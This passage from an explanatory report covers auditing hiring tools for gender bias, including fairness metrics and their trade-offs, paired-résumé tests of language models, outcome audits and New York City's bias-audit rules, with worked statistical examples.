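The first factor is 1 for men and 0.43 for women, so at least one of the other quantities must also differ between them. If the company wants 89% precision for women while shortlisting 80% of those who are qualified, the false positive rate for women must fall to 4.3%, which means shortlisting 30 unqualified women instead of 70. An unqualified man would then be more than twice as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified woman, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.69 to 0.60.

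The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. In the second case, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the tool is no better than chance at telling qualified people from unqualified ones.

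Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified women and men, and the same average score for unqualified women and men. No scoring method can meet all three unless women and men have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, whether people or algorithms assign the scores.

The example shows why. If scores are calibrated in the strict sense, each group's average score equals its base rate. Let q be the average score of qualified applicants and u that of unqualified ones, the same for both genders. Then

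- Men: 0.5q + 0.5u = 0.5
- Women: 0.3q + 0.7u = 0.3

The only solution is q = 1 and u = 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a recruiter choose. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

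A larger compromise might reconcile calibration with equalised odds. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. An auditor who wants full calibration still has to choose between it and equalised odds.

### Fairness to individuals

All these metrics compare groups, and a tool can satisfy them while treating a particular woman badly. An earlier proposal by Dwork and colleagues, which Hardt and colleagues discuss, requires similar people to have similar chances. For any two applicants x and y,

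|P(shortlisted | x) − P(shortlisted | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how different they are in ways that matter for the job. The difficulty is choosing d. Someone has to decide how close a woman with six years' experience and a career break is to a man with eight years and no break.

Group metrics also can't reveal why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, responded to this problem by requiring an explicit causal model, a set of equations for how gender and other factors produce what appears in a person's record. A tool is counterfactually fair to a woman if

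P(shortlisted, gender set to woman | her record) = P(shortlisted, gender set to man | her record)

To calculate the right side for a woman with six years' experience, the model first estimates background factors that gender does not affect. It then changes her gender, keeps those factors fixed and recalculates everything that gender affects. If men take fewer career breaks, it might give her eight years' experience instead of six. A tool that rewards years of experience would then fail the test, even if putting a man's name on her existing résumé didn't change her score.

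The result of a counterfactual fairness test depends on the causal model used. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the designer must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how closely they resemble the actual one. Nobody can observe whether a female applicant would have taken the same degree if she had been a man.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two metrics largely coincide. If changing a person's gender never alters their chance of being selected, and background factors are distributed the same way among women and men, both groups must have the same selection rate.

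### Biased labels, small numbers and hidden groups

Every metric that compares error rates or precision relies on a record of who is qualified. If that record comes from recruiters who undervalued women, their mistakes carry over into the metric.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 women in the example are qualified, but recruiters recorded only 300 of them as qualified. The tool shortlists 240 of those 300. If it treats the 100 overlooked women like the others recorded as unqualified, it shortlists 10 of them. In total, it shortlists 250 of the 400 qualified women, or 62.5%, compared with 80% of qualified men. An audit using the recruiters' labels would still show 80% for both men and women. To find the error, the auditor would need a separate measure of ability, such as a work sample graded without names.

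Demographic parity and the impact ratio don't use the label, so this error can't distort them, but they can't reveal it either.

Ratios are also unstable when few people apply. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each gender and the other has 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would instead have failed the four-fifths rule for disadvantaging men.

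Courts therefore also use significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap of a given size. By a standard chi-squared test, even the larger firm's gap would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% cut-off. Conversely, if a very large employer with 10,000 applicants of each gender selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, its ratio of 0.9 passes the four-fifths rule, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap.

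Averages for women and men can hide what happens to smaller groups. Suppose 500 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool shortlists 200 white men, 250 Black men, 250 white women and 150 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for women and 45% for men, a ratio of 0.89. It is also 40% for Black applicants and 45% for white applicants, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule on both gender and race. But it shortlists only 30% of Black women, against 50% of Black men and white women, a ratio of 0.6.

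The US guidelines tell employers to keep records by sex and by racial or ethnic group, but don't list combinations such as Black women. Checking combinations involves smaller numbers, which makes the ratios less stable. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines suggest considering results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

### Whether the statistics measure fairness at all

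Even when labels are accurate and there are plenty of applicants, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether unequal statistics make a tool unfair. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what a recruiter should believe about a shortlisted person, whereas fairness is usually about how to act. She puts more weight on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects). In the example, this ratio is 10% / 20% = 0.5 for both groups. If it were 0.5 for men and 0.1 for women, the balance between wrongly shortlisting and wrongly rejecting applicants would be more favourable to men.

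Hellman argues that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice, but is not unfair in itself. She prefers to respond by making the tool more accurate, which may mean using a protected trait to set how much weight a model gives other features. A career break, for instance, might predict less about women's performance than about men's. She argues that US law restricts this use of protected traits less than many developers assume, though her legal analysis focuses on race and the Constitution.

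Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects almost all the metrics as requirements of fairness. He imagines giving people coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and assigning the people at random to two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better, so it seems perfectly fair.

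In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and eight have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, ten have 0.6 and ten have 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
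| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there have a nearly even chance of landing heads or tails. The algorithm satisfies only calibration among the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although failing one may be evidence that something is wrong.

Hedden's argument shows that failing a fairness metric does not prove an algorithm unfair. It is less useful to an employer because, as Hedden acknowledges, gender differs from the randomly assigned rooms in his example. It affects what people do and which features they have, and it has been a basis of oppression. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the metrics are not necessary for fairness in every case but argues that his reasoning does not apply to most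 automated decision systems in use.

Calibration has critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and prefers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

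Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness metrics are at best diagnostic and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. His main concern about hiring tools is that vendors advertise passing bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether the tools predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that shortlisted 38% of women and 38% of men at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds but give the employer no information about any candidate. An auditor therefore needs both a fairness metric and evidence that the tool works.

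### Which metric to use for which question

An auditor can calculate selection rates for almost any tool, but the other metrics require a trustworthy label, a measure of similarity or a causal model.

| Question | Metric | Information needed besides gender | Result in the 2,000-applicant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool shortlist equal shares of women and men? | Demographic parity | Decisions | Fails: 31% of women, 45% of men |
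| How large is the gap, relative to the group with the highest rate? | Impact ratio | Decisions | 0.69, below four-fifths |
| Do qualified women and men have the same chance? | Equal opportunity | Decisions and a label | Holds: 80% for both |
| Do unqualified women and men also have the same chance? | Equalised odds | Decisions and a label | Holds: 80% and 10% for both |
| Are shortlisted women and men equally likely to be qualified? | Predictive parity | Decisions and a label | Fails: 77% of women, 89% of men |
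| Does a score mean the same for women and men? | Calibration | Scores and a label | Unknown without scores |
| Do similar applicants have similar chances? | Individual fairness | Each applicant's chances and a measure of similarity | Unknown without that measure |
| Would this woman's chances be the same if she had been a man? | Counterfactual fairness | Her record, the tool and a causal model | Unknown without a causal model |

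## Testing a hiring model with paired résumés

A paired-résumé test gives a hiring model two applications that differ only in a cue to gender, usually the first name, and compares its decisions. If the model selects Daniel for an interview but rejects Laura on the same résumé, their qualifications can't explain the difference. The test therefore doesn't require a record of who is qualified, which most fairness metrics need and employers rarely have.

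Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan closely followed the later design but replaced the employers with language models.

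### The procedure

The test has eight steps, and the early choices limit what the result can mean.

1. Collect job postings. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, which they found through title words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had language models write ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. Real postings are closer to what a hiring tool receives, while a planned list of occupations makes it easier to see whether the result depends on the job.
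2. Build matched profiles. Both versions need the same education, employers, job titles and dates. They should also be good enough to pass sometimes and weak enough to fail sometimes, because a model that accepts everybody has no opportunity to discriminate.
3. Add the cue. Most auditors use names, but a line stating the applicant's gender or a pair of pronouns after the name also works. Names suggest race, age and social class as well, so the auditor needs many of them. Gao and colleagues gave each profile four names, for a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man, and compared women only with men of the same race.
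4. Write the prompt. Gao and colleagues told every model that it was a hiring manager and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. They never varied the wording. Rozado used several versions of the instructions so that the result wouldn't hinge on one phrasing.
5. Choose the form of the decision. The model can answer yes or no, give a score, choose between two candidates or rank a whole pool. The choice should match what the employer's tool does.
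6. Swap the order. If the model sees two candidates together, each gender has to come first equally often.
7. Repeat the runs. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software allows when it picks each word. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, which is meant to give the same answer every time. At higher settings the same prompt can produce a "yes" and then a "no", so the auditor should run it repeatedly and record the share of each answer.
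8. Compare the decisions within each pair, first over all the jobs and then for each occupation.

Swapping one woman's name for another on the same résumé is a useful control. If the model's decision changes about as often between Laura and Emma as between Laura and Daniel, the changes may be due to names in general more than to gender.

Auditors can easily underestimate how much the order of the résumés affects a model's choice. Rozado showed 22 models a job description with two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. The preference for the first candidate was statistically significant in 21 of the 22 models.

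Since women came first half the time, those two percentages imply that the models chose the woman in about 70% of cases when she came first and about 43% when she came second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have found that the models preferred men by 57% to 43%, when across both orders they preferred women. Swapping the order can also mislead, because a model that always picked the first candidate would choose women exactly half the time and look fair, although it had ignored both CVs.

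Labels can mislead in the same way. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, an apparent slight preference for men. Once he alternated the labels between women and men, so that nothing in the prompt indicated gender, the models selected both genders equally. This is good evidence that the names caused the original gap.

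### Working out whether a gap is real

Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, are simple enough to calculate by hand. The model judged 48,048 pairs of applications, one at a time. The two agreement figures below are approximate because they come from the model's overall pass rate, rounded to 91%.

| | Woman passed | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man passed | about 42,400 | 1,750 |
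| Man rejected | 827 | about 3,000 |

The gap in selection rates is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the number of pairs:

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men

The pairs in which both candidates passed or both failed add nothing to the gap. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no decisions, therefore ignores them. If gender made no difference, each disagreement would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like the toss of a fair coin. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the man passed and c for those in which only the woman did. The test statistic is

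χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 922² / 2,577 ≈ 330

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20, so a value of 330 practically rules out chance. If a fair coin toss decided each of the 2,577 pairs, about 1,288 would favour the man, with a standard deviation of about 25. The actual count of 1,750 is 18 standard deviations above that.

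McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each posting supplied eight of them. If the wording of one posting leads a model to prefer women, all eight pairs will tend to favour the woman, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Gao and colleagues therefore treated each posting as a cluster. They repeated the following process 2,000 times: draw 6,006 postings at random from their set of 6,006, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 1.71 to 2.13 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

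Clustering matters most for small gaps. Google's Gemma-4-31B passed only the woman in 586 pairs and only the man in 499. By McNemar's formula, chance would produce a difference that large about 0.9% of the time. The figure rose to 2.3% when Gao and colleagues allowed for clustering.

Names raise a similar problem, because thousands of pairs draw on a limited list of names. If one common name has an unusual effect on a model's output, that can look like an effect of gender, and resampling the postings won't reveal the mistake. An auditor can check for this by resampling the names too, or by testing whether the gap remains when any one name is left out.

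Testing many models also produces false alarms. If no gaps exist, 13 independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each model's p-value has to be below about 0.4%. Gemma's gap is not significant at that threshold. Rozado used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Either correction matters more when auditors test each occupation separately, as the disagreements between audits suggest they should.

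### Thirteen models on the same postings

Gao and colleagues ran the gender test on 13 models. In this table, a positive gap means the model favoured men and a negative gap means it favoured women. The last column is the sum of the two kinds of disagreement divided by 48,048.

| Model | Only the man passed | Only the woman passed | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
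| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 499 | 586 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 | 5.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 | 7.7% |
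| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 | 10.5% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, is also the only one that significantly favours men. Of the 12 newer models, ten significantly favour women, or nine after the Bonferroni correction, and most of their gaps are below one point. The other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, show no significant gap.

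A gap of a given size matters more when the model accepts fewer applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of men and 90% of women, an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of applicants, so its gap of 5.8 points works out to about 28% of women and 22% of men. The impact ratio for men was about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Names can affect decisions even when the overall gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions for the man and the woman in 7.1% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but these differences favored men and women in nearly equal numbers. They may be arbitrary effects of particular names. They could also come from a preference for men in some jobs that offsets a preference for women in others. Gao and colleagues published no breakdown by occupation that would distinguish the two.

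The results also seem sensitive to details of the set-up. GPT-oss-120b passed 45% of applicants in the gender test but only 13% in a companion test of race that used the same postings and prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Audits that disagree

Two more audits found that models favour women. In the VoxDev article *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), researchers describe their own test, in which five models scored about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. The models gave women higher scores than men with comparable education, experience and skills. In Rozado's experiment, all 22 models chose women more often than men. Taken together, the models chose women more often in all 70 occupations, although the difference for carpenters wasn't statistically significant.

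Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the reverse in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested an older kind of tool, which ranks résumés by comparing embeddings, on over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The three models significantly favoured women's names in only 11% of comparisons, and Black men fared especially badly.

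Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job postings. For each posting, they asked each model to choose between a man and an equally qualified woman for a callback. Most of the models favoured men, particularly for better-paid jobs. The postings came from an Indian government job portal, according to eWeek, and Meta's Llama recommended the woman 41% of the time.

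A single, fixed preference can't explain all these results. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, provides the most useful evidence on why they differ.

### An average near zero with gaps on either side

*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a study in which researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each model and occupation. The six included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers changed only the gender given in the request. They then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries.

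Across all occupations, the average gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero. But in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another.

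Employers use scores to decide who goes through, so even a 2.7% gap matters. When the researchers simulated a first screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

An invented example shows how a small gap in scores can have that effect. Suppose men's scores average 60 and women's 58.4, which is 2.7% lower, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13. If the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 60, half the men and 45% of the women pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If the employer raises the cut-off to 82, only 4.5% of men and 3.5% of women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.77. The results meet the four-fifths rule only at the lower cut-off, so an auditor needs to know which cut-off the employer will use.

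Other audits found a similar pattern, in which models tended to favour the gender associated with an occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) used more than 14,000 artificial CVs, designed to represent the Mexican labour market, and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when switched to men's, while men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when switched to women's. One exception was the post of chief financial officer, for which the model favoured women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that women received fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in those associated with women.

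Rozado's results also fit this pattern, even though his models favoured women nearly everywhere. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more often the models chose the woman (correlation 0.48). Models therefore generally seem to favour whichever gender is more common in the job, and a particular model in a particular test may also lean towards women or men overall.

An audit's result can therefore depend on which postings it uses. The same model could appear biased against women if the auditor uses mostly postings for truck drivers and electricians, but against men if the postings are mostly for nurses and receptionists. Gao and colleagues' entry-level postings, with titles such as "assistant" and "coordinator", may include many jobs commonly held by women, which could explain part of the advantage they found for women.

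### Bias in the writing as well as the scoring

Most paired tests use one fixed résumé, so they can't detect bias in how a résumé was written. *Automating inequality?* could detect it because the test had models write the résumés. The models described women more often as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, the kind of work that seldom leads to promotion, according to Antipov. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still tell from the wording, 81% of the time, whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man.

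To separate the effect of the text from the effect of knowing the applicant's gender, researchers can vary the two independently. Let S(t, g) be the average score of résumés that a model wrote for gender t and that the researchers then labelled as belonging to gender g. The total gap splits into two parts:

S(man, man) − S(woman, woman) = [S(man, man) − S(man, woman)] + [S(man, woman) − S(woman, woman)]

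The left-hand bracket shows the effect of changing only the label, as in an ordinary paired-résumé test, and the right-hand bracket shows the effect of changing only the text. Both contributed to the gap in the study. A woman could therefore lose out both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model read it, and hiding her name from the second model would remove only the bias that comes from the label.

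The effect of the text is probably smaller for real applicants than in the basic experiment, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve an existing résumé supplies details of their education and experience. When the researchers gave the models detailed information of this kind, the résumés for women and men became more alike, but the bias in scoring persisted.

The researchers also tried changing the instructions. Asking the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, several times the bias it was supposed to correct. Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on this sort of instruction.

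### Which explanations hold up

Gao and colleagues explain the differences between models mainly by age. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns from its training text, that later post-training made models favour women and Black applicants, and that more mature methods then returned some models to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +1.92 points in 2023, −1.85 in 2024 and +0.11 in 2026.

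*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe an earlier stage of the research behind *Automating inequality?*. It reported that models discriminated against women, and more so when models both wrote and screened the CVs. Two years later, with newer models, the average gender gap was near zero.

But the models' age can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, and they compared finished products, so they couldn't isolate the effect of post-training. The audit that VoxDev describes included a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet found that the models favoured women. Llama favoured men in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit, but both Llama models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured women. The audits may have used different versions, but their tasks also differed, and there is direct evidence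 that the task affects the result.

Rozado tested the same models on the same CVs in two ways. When the models had to choose between two candidates, they preferred women by 56.9% to 43.1%. When they scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference. If the models had chosen whichever candidate they would have scored higher, they would have chosen women roughly 52% or 53% of the time. Comparing the candidates directly seems to have made the preference stronger.

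One reason may be that a forced choice doesn't allow a tie. When two CVs are equally good, the model still has to pick one, and gender, position and labels are among the few differences left. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's prompt left even fewer, because it described the man and the woman as equally qualified. Tests that score applicants one at a time are therefore more relevant to an employer whose tool does the same, while forced choices are more relevant to one who asks a chatbot which of two finalists to hire.

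Hiring tools also summarise résumés and rank applicants, which a yes-or-no test doesn't cover. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. The summaries changed in meaningful ways more often when the researchers altered the cue to race than when they altered the cue to gender. A biased summary could influence a recruiter even if the model never made a decision about the applicant.

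The gender cue itself has a smaller but measurable effect. When Rozado added a line stating gender alongside each candidate's name, the share of choices that went to women rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Adding pronouns helped both women and men, and candidates who listed them won 53% of comparisons against those who didn't. In *Automating inequality?*, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap when a name replaced the stated gender, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reasonably concludes that a result from one set-up can't describe every employer's software.

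Occupation has the broadest support of these explanations, because the same pattern appears in audits that used different models, countries, tasks and cues. The form of the task comes next, since Rozado changed it while holding the models and CVs constant. The age of the model probably matters too, but the evidence for it will remain weaker until someone tests many older models, or the same model before and after post-training, on the same task. Whether AI favours women or men in hiring depends on the model, the job and the task.

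### What the tests cannot show about real hiring

A paired-résumé test detects disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact, because real women and men don't submit identical résumés. For example, if a tool rejects everyone with a long career break, which women are more likely to have, the test will find no gap because the man's version contains the same break as the woman's.

Paired testing can also exaggerate how much gender matters. Rozado deliberately used CVs of similar quality, so small cues could decide the outcome. In a real applicant pool, differences in experience may outweigh those cues. But he points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched, and even a slight preference can add up when a tool screens thousands of people.

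Most of these audits test general-purpose models with prompts written by the researchers. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another résumé-screening audit, acknowledges that its design doesn't reflect the behaviour of custom-tuned hiring systems or the platforms that vendors sell to HR departments. Such a system might use a different prompt, combine the model's score with other information or hide names before the model sees them. An employer therefore can't rely on a published test of the underlying model to establish whether a product is fair.

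A test on fixed résumés may be a poor guide to how a hiring tool ranks applicants who have used AI to rewrite theirs. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated job seekers using a model to tailor their résumés to a posting. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Even after statements that the original résumés didn't support were removed or replaced, more than a third of the original top five were still displaced. The experiment didn't examine gender, but if women and men use AI rewriting tools at different rates, or the tools rewrite their résumés differently, the rankings could develop a gender gap that the original test would miss.

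None of these experiments followed an application to an interview or a job offer. A recruiter might overrule a biased score, never look at it, or see only the candidates the tool passed, so measuring the effect on real applicants requires records of what happened to them.

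## Checking a hiring system in use by its outcomes

An outcome audit examines what happened to real applicants. The auditor uses an employer's or software vendor's records to count how many women and men passed each stage, then checks whether the requirements of the job explain any gap. This can reveal disparate impact that a paired-résumé test misses. But real applicants differ in many ways besides gender, so a gap alone doesn't show what caused it.

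### Counting who gets through

The auditor first lists the stages of the hiring process, for example a completed application, a recommendation from the software, an interview and an offer. For each stage, the auditor needs records of everyone who entered it, including those rejected, and of the cut-off used at the time. Small gaps at separate stages multiply. Suppose women's selection rate is 90% of men's when the software screens applications, again when recruiters choose whom to interview, and again when managers make offers. The impact ratio at each stage is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below it.

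Auditors also need to know each applicant's gender. Employers can ask for it and hide the answers from recruiters and from the software, but many people don't answer. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, whose software screens applicants for other firms. Gender was missing for 52% of the 3.4 million applicants. If people who left the question blank fared differently from those who answered, the impact ratio will be wrong. An auditor can partly check for this by comparing how often the tool selects people who answered and people who didn't.

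Guessing gender from first names fills in missing data but introduces errors, and it can't identify non-binary applicants. Even asking applicants for their gender may not help much with small groups. Only 0.07% of pymetrics applicants, about 2,400 people, chose "Other". They were spread over 1,746 positions, an average of fewer than two per position, which is too few to calculate a selection rate for each job.

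The auditor then calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each job separately, because combining jobs can hide opposite biases. In this invented example, an employer uses one tool to fill two kinds of job:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 for women |
| Receptionist | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.60 for men |
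| Both together | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 1.00 |

This risk is especially serious for gender, since language models often favour whichever gender is more common in an occupation.

To check whether chance could explain a gap, Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test for two proportions, which divides the gap by its expected random variation:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

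Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. For the engineers, z = 0.20 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × 0.00625) = 5.1. Any value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this gap is almost certainly not random.

### Job relevance and better alternatives

A significant gap may still reflect something the job requires. To find out, the auditor can compare the scores of people the employer hired with their later performance, separately for women and men. Sales figures are a better measure of performance than supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Only people who were hired have a performance record, and most of them scored well, so the narrow range of scores can make a useful tool look like a weak predictor of performance.

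An easier check is to submit the same CV more than once. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group created ten identical listings for a technologist's job and ten identical candidates, then did the same for a legal officer's job. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to determine whether a candidate received an interview or a rejection. Both platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the human-written originals, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

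These findings are about reliability, not gender, but an auditor could mistake random variation in scores for a gender gap. Random variation also makes it harder to defend a tool as a measure of what the job requires.

If the tool does predict performance, the auditor looks for another version that works as well with a smaller gap. Suppose an employer's tool rewards unbroken employment. Of the people it selects, 70% meet their targets after a year, and women's impact ratio is 0.72. A second version, which counts total experience instead, also achieves 70%, with a ratio of 0.86. A third version ignores experience and achieves 61%, with a ratio of 0.95. The second version is better than the first, while the third narrows the gap further but predicts less well. The employer would need a trial to get these figures, because past records don't show how people rejected by the original tool would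 have performed.

This search matters legally in the United States because, under Title VII, a claimant can win even if the practice is job-related by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative with less disparate impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not do either check on pymetrics, because they had no measure of job performance and could not see which other models the company might have built.

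### New York City's rule for scores

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that implement it, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

For tools that accept or reject people, the auditor calculates ordinary selection rates. Tools that only give scores have no built-in cut-off, so the rules use a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The city's official example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The city gives the percentages, from which the numbers above the median follow:

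| | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |

The ratio of 0.82 is above four-fifths, and the gap isn't statistically significant (z = 1.24). But few employers interview half of their applicants. If this employer interviewed only the top ten scorers, and eight were men, the selection rates would be 8.7% for men and 2.6% for women, a ratio of 0.30, while the published audit would still show 0.82.

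The rules also require ratios for combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. In the same example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. But these figures are unstable because each group has fewer than 20 people.

An audit can meet the city's rules and still reveal little about a particular job. The official example for tools that select applicants combines data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues object that this obscures differences between positions. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

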